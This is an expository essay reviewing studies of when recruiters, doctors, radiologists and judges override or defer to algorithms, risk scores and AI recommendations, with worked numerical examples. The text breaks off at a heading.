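Suppose a recruiter gets a reward of 100 for each candidate who passes the interview, and that one kind of candidate passes 30% of the time and the other 20%. The better kind is worth 10 more on average, but the recruiter has a bias worth 15 against them, so they get an interview only when a random shift in the recruiter's mood favors them by more than 5. If that mood never varied, they would never be interviewed, and an algorithm trained on these decisions could not learn how good they were. Because it does vary, a few are interviewed, and the algorithm can learn from the results. A recruiter's inconsistency can therefore produce useful data, but if there is too little of it, the algorithm copies the bias.

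Cowgill ran an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm was trained on past applications to predict which candidates would pass the company's interviews, and it overrode experienced screeners in randomly selected cases. Interviewers didn't know who had chosen each candidate. Candidates whom the algorithm picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than those whom both favoured. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, and once at work they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

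Many of these candidates had no referral or previous experience, or had a degree from a less prestigious college. Part of their advantage was in soft skills such as leadership, which people often assume humans judge better than machines do. A basic linear formula could reproduce 70% to 90% of the algorithm's productivity gain, so the screeners were mostly giving the wrong weight to a few ordinary facts.

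When Cowgill combined the screeners' ratings with the algorithm's to predict who would pass, nearly all the weight fell on the algorithm's ratings. The screeners were not better judges of any group of candidates. But their ratings and the algorithm's were based on the same résumés, so the screeners had no private information that could justify an override. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about overrides by managers who have spoken to a candidate for an hour.

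### Interviews by a machine, decisions by people

Recruiters would expect to learn from an interview what the score leaves out. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether recruiters have to conduct the interview themselves. They worked with a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

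Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to end up in a job that lasted at least a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later, whereas we would expect the additional hires to leave sooner if recruiters had simply lowered their standards. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hired workers were no less productive, although productivity records exist for only some of them.

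The recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted that AI interviews would lead to lower retention, and only 13% predicted higher.

Recruiters also relied more on the interview score when they had conducted the interview themselves. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points in those cases, compared with about 7 points when the AI had conducted the interview. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test.

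The recruiters may have been right to rely less on an interview they did not conduct, if they could not ask the follow-up questions they wanted. But people tend to be too confident in their own interviews, and the test score may have deserved more weight all along. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the interviewer and the recruiters' weights changed together. In the transcripts, the AI's interviews covered more of the required topics on average, which is some evidence in their favor.

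None of these recruiters overrode a recommendation, since the AI only collected information. The result is still relevant to overrides because private information, which the recruiter has and the algorithm lacks, is supposed to justify them. If a machine can collect and record that information, an algorithm could eventually use it too, and recruiters would have less private information.

About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems disrupted another 7%. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The recruiting firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid post there as Chief AI Economist after the study ended.

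### Recruiters who stop checking

A recruiter can also fail by not overriding an algorithm when she should. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge each applicant's mathematical ability. Some recruiters received recommendations from algorithms of different quality. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the applicants had all taken an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known for everybody.

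Recruiters with the better algorithm made worse decisions than those with the poorer one. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé and followed the advice blindly, while the others stayed alert and improved as they went along. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that the problem was greatest among experienced recruiters, who did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better algorithm.

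Dell’Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, and a better algorithm leaves fewer mistakes to find. Suppose one algorithm is right 70% of the time, and a recruiter who checks its advice corrects a third of its errors. Together they are right 80% of the time. Another algorithm is right 78% of the time, and the recruiter decides that it isn't worth checking. The firm has bought a better algorithm and gets worse decisions. (These numbers are invented.)

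Cowgill's screeners also deferred to the algorithm once they saw its judgement, which probably did no harm, because their own ratings added almost nothing to it. The recruiters given Dell'Acqua's poorer algorithm do seem to have added something, since they did better than those given the better one. A firm should therefore find out whether alert recruiters improve on its algorithm before it tries to keep them alert.

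Deference is more worrying if the algorithm discriminates. Employers often keep a human reviewer partly to catch this, and *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers do. In the experiment, 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Names and student societies on the résumés signalled whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the white and non-white candidates were about equally qualified. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured neither group, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

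Some of the biased recommendations were extreme, but others copied the preferences real language models had shown when ranking résumés. Participants followed the bias whether it matched common stereotypes or reversed them, so they weren't only using the AI to justify prejudices they already held. The advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%.

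The experiment's design made the bias unusually hard to resist. The candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the advice did not end up with worse candidates. They could detect the bias only from a pattern across recommendations, and each participant saw just two biased sets. A recruiter who sees hundreds might notice it. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would follow the AI in choosing a clearly worse candidate. But many real shortlists contain several people of similar merit, and a reviewer who looks at one case at a time gives little protection against bias in choosing among them.

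There is still little evidence from working recruiters on whether their overrides help. At the Danish job site Jobindex, recruiters assess an algorithm's list of candidates, add people from their own searches and decide whom to contact. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports a 2026 study that followed this system for 17 months and 41,390 jobs. The study measured how much recruiters used the system and how often they completed their task, but not how well the people hired performed. Jobindex could test whether its recruiters are right to reject a recommendation by contacting a random sample of the rejected candidates and seeing how many get the job.

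## Clinicians who overrode alerts, guidelines and scores in routine care

Doctors override most of the computer warnings they see. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record and interrupts with an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as a recorded allergy, a clash with another drug, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can cancel the order or dismiss the alert. These alerts are predictions only in a loose sense, because they follow fixed rules and don't estimate how likely harm is.

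Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Some recent figures are higher. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that staff at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* gives an override rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds.

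In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors reviewed charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. They approved of anywhere from 29% to 100% of the overrides. The share was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts, and 14% to 57% for alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but they applied criteria their own team had written, so these figures measure expert opinion rather than harm. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event.

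### Why a good doctor may override nearly every alert

A high override rate may mean that the alerts are bad, not the doctors. Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 50 would cause a serious reaction. The software flags 45 of those 50, and also flags a tenth of the 9,950 harmless orders, or 995. Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts, about 4%, are worth acting on. A doctor with perfect judgment would override the other 995, which is an override rate of 96%. A second doctor who also overrides 96% of the alerts, but picks them at random, would stop only about 2 of the 45 dangerous orders. We can't tell these two doctors apart by their override rates. (The numbers are invented.)

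The Alabama alerts seem to have had this problem. In 90% of them, the doctor had ordered a drug related to the one on the patient's allergy list, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. In 70%, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely switch off between half and two-thirds of its allergy alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a similar problem at another institution, where most alerts were correct about the drug but many were irrelevant to the patient.

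Bad alerts can't fully explain the overrides, though. Doctors who read each alert should override it more often if the patient has taken the drug before. Yet the Alabama staff overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had received the drug and 98.8% for those with no record of it. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and click on a meaningless reason to get past them. So most of the overrides may have been harmless, but the few useful alerts went unread too.

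Doctors override alerts more selectively when the alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genetic tests show that they break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient's record showed earlier use of such a painkiller and about 4% when it didn't. The clinicians were evidently distinguishing between patients, although earlier use doesn't prove that a drug is safe.

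Overrides can be appropriate even after clinics remove weak alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care after the clinics had screened out many unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The other third exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

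### A guideline on blood thinners

Some clinical guidelines start from a risk score, which makes them much closer to the recommendations judges receive. One of the best known of these guidelines covers atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes about five times as likely. The blood thinner warfarin prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. To help doctors decide whom to treat, the CHADS2 score gives patients one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. American guidelines have based treatment on scores like this since 2006.

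Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system. They searched the doctors' notes to find when each doctor first mentioned the score. Before then, doctors treated about half their patients, almost regardless of the score. Afterwards, prescribing rates fell by 4.9 percentage points for low scorers and rose by 1.6 points for high scorers. Doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so not knowing the guideline explains few of the departures.

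To find out whether the departures helped, the researchers pooled eight randomised trials and used machine learning to estimate how the benefit of treatment varied between patients. Warfarin cut the chance of a stroke by 6 percentage points at the 90th percentile of benefit and by 3 points at the 10th. If doctors were departing from the guideline because they could spot patients with unusually large or small benefits, their prescriptions should have tracked these estimates. The prescriptions hardly did, and the doctors chose patients about as well as random selection would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused, and a guideline using everything learned from the trials would have prevented 22% more.

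Most departures therefore looked like mistakes, but the same five researchers have since changed their conclusion. The trials were too small to show how the harm of treatment varied between patients. In the veterans' data, the patients with the most to gain from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding, which CHADS2 leaves out. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the assumption that the extra bleeding warfarin causes is unrelated to its benefit with the assumption that this bleeding rises in proportion to the patient's existing risk.

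An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that treating 1,000 high scorers with warfarin prevents 60 strokes and treating 1,000 low scorers prevents 30. If warfarin causes 24 bleeds in each group, it prevents 2.5 strokes per bleed among high scorers and 1.25 among low scorers, so the guideline's order is right. If it instead causes 36 bleeds among high scorers and 12 among low scorers, it prevents about 1.7 strokes per bleed among high scorers and 2.5 among low scorers. A doctor who wants to prevent as many strokes as possible for a given number of bleeds should then start with the low scorers.

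Under the first assumption, Abaluck and colleagues estimate that no doctor did better than strict adherence to CHADS2 would have. Under the second, they estimate that more than 90% did, and that strict adherence could do worse than treating patients at random.

The second assumption seems more plausible. If warfarin doubles everybody's risk of bleeding, it adds 2 percentage points for a patient who starts at 2% and 8 points for one who starts at 8%. The trials offer a little support, because patients with a higher predicted risk bled more if they were treated. The same wasn't true of untreated patients, which is odd, since a good measure of bleeding risk should predict bleeding in both groups. The trials also mostly enrolled healthier people. The average bleeding risk without treatment was 2.7% in the trials, compared with a predicted 5.0% for the veterans.

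The doctors' prescriptions responded to bleeding risk as well as to benefit. The guideline left out bleeding risk, which makes it an omitted payoff in the terms used for judges and managers, and doctors overrode the guideline partly to account for it. Individual doctors still varied a great deal. In Chan's summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them worked better than strict adherence, when each ranking was scored under whichever assumption was worse for it. Pooling the doctors' decisions this way resembles the predicted judge in the bail studies.

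### When the patient is a doctor

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors and their close relatives in Sweden followed guidelines on prescription drugs less often than other people did. The study used national records to measure adherence to 63 guidelines, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain antidepressants in pregnancy. People with no doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. For doctors and their partners, parents and children, the rate was 3.8 percentage points lower, after accounting for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that departures from guidelines don't come mainly from ignorance or poor communication, since doctors should then follow guidelines more closely when they are patients themselves.

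The gap was about as large for guidelines that recommend avoiding a drug as for guidelines that recommend taking one, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because doctors are more comfortable with drugs or can get them more easily. The gap was smaller, but still present, where the evidence behind the guideline was stronger. For instance, pregnant women with a doctor in the family differed less from other pregnant women in their use of drugs that are ruled out in pregnancy than in their use of drugs that are allowed when clearly needed. We would expect this pattern if medical families used their knowledge to decide which guidelines to take seriously.

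The gap was largest for antibiotics. Those guidelines exist partly to protect everybody by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria, while a stronger antibiotic might benefit the patient who takes it. A doctor who gets one for her own child may understand the guideline but care more about the child than about limiting resistance.

The Swedish results and the 2022 warfarin results differ because the researchers measured different things. In the warfarin study, Abaluck and colleagues compared prescriptions with estimated benefits, and the prescriptions looked poor. In the Swedish study, Finkelstein and colleagues found that the people who departed from guidelines were those with the most knowledge and the most at stake. Both results could be true if doctors are sincere but overconfident, and Finkelstein and colleagues say they can't separate overconfidence from expertise with their data. They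 also didn't measure whether the medical families' choices made them healthier. The 2025 warfarin results make the expertise explanation more believable than it was when the Swedish study came out, at least for guidelines that cover one disease without accounting for the patient's others.

### Testing whether doctors know more than a score

Doctors could have useful information that a score lacks and still make worse decisions than the score, if they weigh the ordinary facts badly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test of whether experts have such information, regardless of how good their decisions are. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests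 and whether the patient has fainted, to estimate the risk of sending such a patient home. It runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can go home.

The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if, within 30 days, the patient neither died nor returned and was admitted. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

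| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors look worse than most of these rules largely because they admitted more people. They did about as well as the rule of admitting everyone who scores above 0, which would admit people at a similar rate. The rule with the most correct decisions would miss more than a quarter of the patients in danger, so few hospitals would want it.

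The test itself starts from the claim that the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts. In symbols, this is

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

where $X$ is the nine facts, $\hat{Y}$ is the doctor's decision and $Y$ is whether the patient had a bad outcome. It means that among patients with the same nine facts, the decision is unrelated to the outcome.

To check this, the researchers matched patients into pairs that were identical on all nine facts. Suppose the doctors admitted one patient in a pair and discharged the other, and the first then needed an urgent procedure while the second recovered at home. Both decisions were correct, and swapping them would have made both wrong. If the doctors had been guessing, the swapped decisions would have been just as likely to be correct.

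The researchers then swapped the two decisions in each pair with 50% probability, counted the errors across all pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the doctors had no extra information, their real decisions should contain about as many errors as a typical shuffled set. If they contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled sets, the doctors must have known something else.

Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes. This was true of only 44 of 1,000 identical pairs. The swap increased errors in 42 of them and reduced errors in 2. If the doctors had no extra information, the split should have been roughly even, and getting 42 out of 44 by luck is as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. The doctors could therefore tell apart patients who were identical on the nine facts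 used in the score. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make bleeding worse and aren't among those facts.

This is good evidence that the information exists, but it doesn't show how useful it is, since 44 pairs out of 1,000 is not many. An algorithm with access to the whole medical record might also have data on the blood thinners. The doctors' decisions could also have influenced the outcomes. An admitted patient is easier to operate on than one at home, so some admissions may have led to procedures that made the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for this. They are less worried about selective labels, because a different doctor, usually a specialist, decides on the procedure, and because the records show which discharged patients came back.

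A hospital could act on these results by keeping the score and asking the doctor what she knows that the score doesn't include. If the hospital replaced her with the score, it would lose that knowledge, even if the score made fewer errors than she did.

### Software that asks radiologists to look again

Some radiologists who screen for breast cancer now use software that makes a prediction from the same images they see. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and if either found them suspicious, they conferred with a senior colleague about whether to recall her for more tests. For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used software from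 Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

The software tags the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious ones, the radiologist reads the images first, and an alert appears only if she finds nothing. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. Reading the images first makes it harder for her to follow the software without looking for herself.

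Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their minds in 1,077 (48%). The sites recalled 541 of those women, and 204 had cancer. That is 38% of these recalls, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group read with software. Eisemann and colleagues write that the screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. This may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them, but the overall results are consistent with the alert leading to extra detections. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. One extra cancer per 1,000 would be about 260 in the whole software group.

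The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the software. Many used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old program for the rest. Some of the 204 additional cancers may have been harmless, since 61 were confined to the milk ducts and such cancers may never spread.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform a doctor only by disagreeing with her, and argue that doctors don't know what to do with advice that contradicts their own view. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knew whether they were right to. At the cancer rate found among accepted alerts, about 220 of the women whose alerts were rejected would have had cancer if the radiologists had rejected alerts at random, and none if they had rejected only false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues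 planned to check after two to three years, when missed cancers should have come to light.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 British study with a longer follow-up, ran Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms and used 39 months of later records. The software flagged a quarter of the cancers that had appeared between screenings in women whom radiologists had cleared. It also wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women than the first radiologist had. So radiologists clear some women whom software would correctly flag, but these radiologists never saw the software's results, and a second look might have changed their minds. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that provides a second look. After two radiologists had read the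 cases, those the software flagged went to another review, which found additional cancers.

Radiologists in PRAIM also overrode the software on some examinations it had tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 of these for discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than 3 for the alerts they accepted. Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the examinations tagged normal unread. In the simulation, recalls were 15% lower than without the software, instead of 2.5% lower, and the gain in detection shrank only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

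By the cutoff rule for biopsies, those recalls were worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many women might accept that ratio, because a recall usually means a few anxious days and more images, while a missed cancer can be fatal. The ratio does not include the time radiologists spent reading about 155,000 examinations tagged normal to find the 20 cancers.

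## Randomised trials of risk scores in court

A judge who does worse than a risk score might still do better with it than without it. To test whether scores help judges, researchers working with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab have run trials in American courts in which the judge sees the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The researchers work out the PSA's recommendation in every case, so they also know when a judge's decision differed from a recommendation she hadn't seen.

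In these trials, the judge mainly chooses between demanding cash bail and releasing the defendant without it. Releasing someone who is then arrested again is a false negative, and demanding cash from someone who would not have been arrested again if released without it is a false positive. Nobody can count the false positives because of the selective labels problem, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can still reveal whether the score raises or lowers their number.

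Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 190 have a new arrest and 560 don't. With the score, she also releases 750, but 180 have a new arrest and 570 don't, so there are 10 fewer false negatives. Because defendants were assigned at random, about the same number in each half, $N$, would have had no new arrest if released. The false positives are the members of this group she didn't release. There are $N - 560$ of them without the score and $N - 570$ with it, so there are also about 10 fewer false positives, whatever $N$ is.

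To add the two kinds of error together, somebody has to decide how bad each one is:

$$\text{loss} = FN + \ell \times FP$$

Here $FN$ and $FP$ are the shares of all cases that end in each error, and $\ell$ is the harm of an unnecessary demand for cash divided by the harm of a release that leads to a new arrest. If $\ell$ is 1, the loss is the misclassification rate, which is the share of decisions that were wrong.

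The score never decided a case alone in these trials, but researchers can still compare it with the judge by calculating a range, as in the lending example. The range is narrow if the judge rarely required cash bail when the score recommended release.

### One judge in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and treated the decisions as those of one judge. According to the 2024 draft of their paper, the judge disagreed with the PSA in 284 of the 943 cases (30%) where the judge did not see it. In 195 of those disagreements, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant without cash bail. When the judge saw the PSA, disagreement fell to 232 of 948 cases (24%).

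Based on the other half of the trial, the judge would probably have disagreed with the PSA in most of those 232 cases even without seeing it. A study that recorded only the overrides would not have shown this.

Seeing the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The misclassification rate hardly changed, and the small differences in false positives and false negatives could be due to chance. When the researchers looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release, they found no sign that seeing the recommendations helped the judge choose which to reject.

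Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's decisions, with no clear difference in false negatives. This is partly because the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%.

Whether the additional false positives make a score worse overall depends on $\ell$. Suppose that among 100 defendants a judge makes 16 false negatives and 14 false positives, while a score makes 13 false negatives and 20 false positives. (The numbers are invented.)

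| Harm of a false positive relative to a false negative ($\ell$) | Judge's loss | Score's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19.5 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 2 | 44 | 53 |

The risk score is better than the judge for anyone who thinks unnecessary cash bail is less than half as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest; otherwise, the judge is better.

Because some outcomes are missing in Dane County, the ratio $\ell$ at which the ranking of the judge and the PSA changes is uncertain. With new arrests as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did clearly better than the PSA if $\ell$ was at least 1.78. Below that, the result was ambiguous, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The paper's summary omits this ambiguity and says that the PSA classified defendants less well than the judge. The evidence for that claim is stronger for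 missed court dates and violent arrests, where the 2024 draft reports that the PSA had a significantly higher misclassification rate than the judge.

The judge's advantage may come more from leniency than from skill. Under the cutoff rule used for biopsies, a person who sets $\ell$ at 1.78 should require cash bail only from defendants with at least a 64% chance of a new arrest. Only about a quarter of the people in the trial were arrested again, so probably few defendants had a risk that high. A court that required cash bail from almost nobody might have had a lower loss than either the judge or the PSA.

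The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to recommend cash bail or release. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions, and would have produced substantially more false positives among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. This is weak evidence about what AI could do in a courtroom, because Llama 3 dates from 2024, the researchers didn't train it on the outcomes of past cases, and it had less information about each defendant than the judge did.

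Ben-Michael and colleagues then searched for the kinds of case in which the PSA would help. Under the best rule they found, the judge would see the PSA only if the defendant had fairly high scores for missing court and for a new arrest, as well as a warning flag for violence. This rule would have lowered the misclassification rate by only about 1 percentage point.

### Why outcomes in the county didn't change

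The county had already received a final report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The DMF, or decision-making framework, is the local table that turns PSA scores into recommendations. The report found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the court granted release without cash bail to 45% when it had the PSA and 58% when it didn't. Most of the defendants affected by this difference had to pay $500 or less.

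These changes had no visible effect on defendants' behaviour. In the half of cases with the PSA, 28% had a new arrest before the case ended, compared with 27% in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and racial disparities did not differ significantly between the two halves either.

One of the two explanations that Danser and colleagues offer as their best guess is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Missing data may account for part of this small difference, because the comparison covers only people who spent at least one day out of jail, and the high scorers whom the court held throughout may have been the riskiest.

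The other explanation is that bail had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave well if the court demanded bail and badly if it didn't. The bail decision would not have changed how the other 95% behaved. A judge could therefore become much better or much worse at spotting risk without visibly changing the county's rate of new arrests.

The error rates that Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated avoid this problem, because they depend on what each defendant would have done if released without bail. But this also means that a judge's decision to require cash bail counts as correct even if the defendant pays it, goes home and commits a crime.

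The final report also mentions that the prosecutor and defence lawyer received the PSA whenever the judge did, so the trial tested the effect of giving the score to all three, including any effect on the lawyers' arguments. The lawyers' access slightly weakens the estimates of error rates, which assume that the PSA affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision about cash bail. That assumption could fail if a lawyer warned a client about a high score, or if a judge who saw one released the defendant but added drug tests.

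### Risk scores and what bail can change

A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but a judge also needs to know whether cash bail would change that. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four types. A "safe" defendant will have no new arrest with or without cash bail, and a "hopeless" one will have a new arrest either way. Cash bail prevents a new arrest for a "preventable" defendant and causes one for a "backlash" defendant, perhaps because he loses his job after a week in jail. A risk score cannot separate preventable defendants from hopeless ones, since both would have a new arrest if released without bail.

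In the simplest version of their model, a judge should demand cash if

$$p_0 - k\,p_1 > c$$

where $p_0$ is the chance of a new arrest without cash bail and $p_1$ is the chance with it. The cost of demanding cash is $c$, measured against the harm of a new arrest after release without bail, which is set at 1. The weight $k$ is how bad a new arrest is if the judge had demanded cash. Using a risk score alone amounts to setting $k$ at zero, as if a crime by someone on cash bail did no harm.

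Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail, and $c$ is 0.2. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 40%. Based on the risk score alone, both should have to post cash bail, since 0.4 is more than 0.2. But if $k$ is 1, bail is worth 0.3 for the first defendant and nothing for the second, so only the first should have to pay.

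If the Dane County estimate is right, $p_0 - p_1$ averages at most about 5 percentage points there. With $k = 1$, cash bail would then be worthwhile for an average defendant only if it did less than a twentieth as much harm as a new arrest.

The model can also include regret, an extra penalty for a decision when the alternative would have turned out well. Demanding cash from a safe defendant then counts as worse than demanding it from a preventable one, even though neither is arrested again. Imai and colleagues define a "triage score" as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. They have not yet built one for courts, so the paper is about how to judge decisions and which rules would be best under different values.

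### Judges in Utah

Imai and colleagues applied this model to a trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any online search they ran on the defendant's criminal history, and the PSA if the case had been randomly assigned to include it. The researchers obtained the same files, so the judges had much less information that the researchers lacked than judges in most courts would have.

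The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the judge in Dane County was more lenient than it. These percentages come from the counts and shares in the papers:

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended against release without cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judges refused such release, without seeing the PSA | 25% | 82% |
| Judges refused such release, after seeing the PSA | 26% | 76% |
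| Judges disagreed with the PSA, without seeing it | 30% | 58% |
| Judges disagreed with the PSA, after seeing it | 24% | 52% |

Following the PSA would have meant demanding cash about equally often in both places, and showing it to judges raised their agreement with it by about 6 percentage points in each. The places differed mainly in how often judges demanded cash. When the PSA recommended release, Utah judges who saw the recommendation still demanded cash 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who didn't see it.

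The judges' harsher decisions were not completely arbitrary. Among defendants whom the PSA would have released but whose judges didn't see it, 14.0% of those who faced cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those who didn't. The judges may have responded to something worrying in the officer's statement, or to differences in criminal history that a yes-or-no recommendation hides. Bail may also have caused some of the arrests. Even so, 86% of those who faced cash bail were not arrested again, although some of them spent part of the two years in jail.

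The researchers compared decisions by judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone, and the ranking depended on the values they assumed. Judges who saw the PSA demanded cash less often, so their decisions became preferable to those of judges without it as the assumed penalty for cash bail rose. A small penalty for regret also favoured judges with the PSA, but larger penalties had less additional effect. The ranking was less clear when the researchers also considered whether bail would have prevented the new arrest, because it then depended on how many defendants of each type the judges had dealt with.

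Imai and colleagues don't say whether the PSA alone would do better overall than the judges. But it would have required cash bail from less than half as many people as the judges did, so it must be better if cash bail is harmful enough.

The researchers also used the data to find the simple rule that would do best under each set of values. As they gave more weight to the harm of cash bail, the judges' decisions lost value much faster than the rules did. The comparison favours the rules, however, because the researchers fitted a new one to each set of values while the judges' decisions stayed the same.

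The trial randomly assigned which cases came with the PSA, so the comparison of judges with and without it is reliable. The estimates for the PSA alone and for the fitted rule also assume that the files contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in a court with live hearings. But the researchers used a language model to condense each officer's statement into a few numbers, which could have lost a detail that mattered to the judge.

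### Why Dane County differs from the mid-Atlantic city

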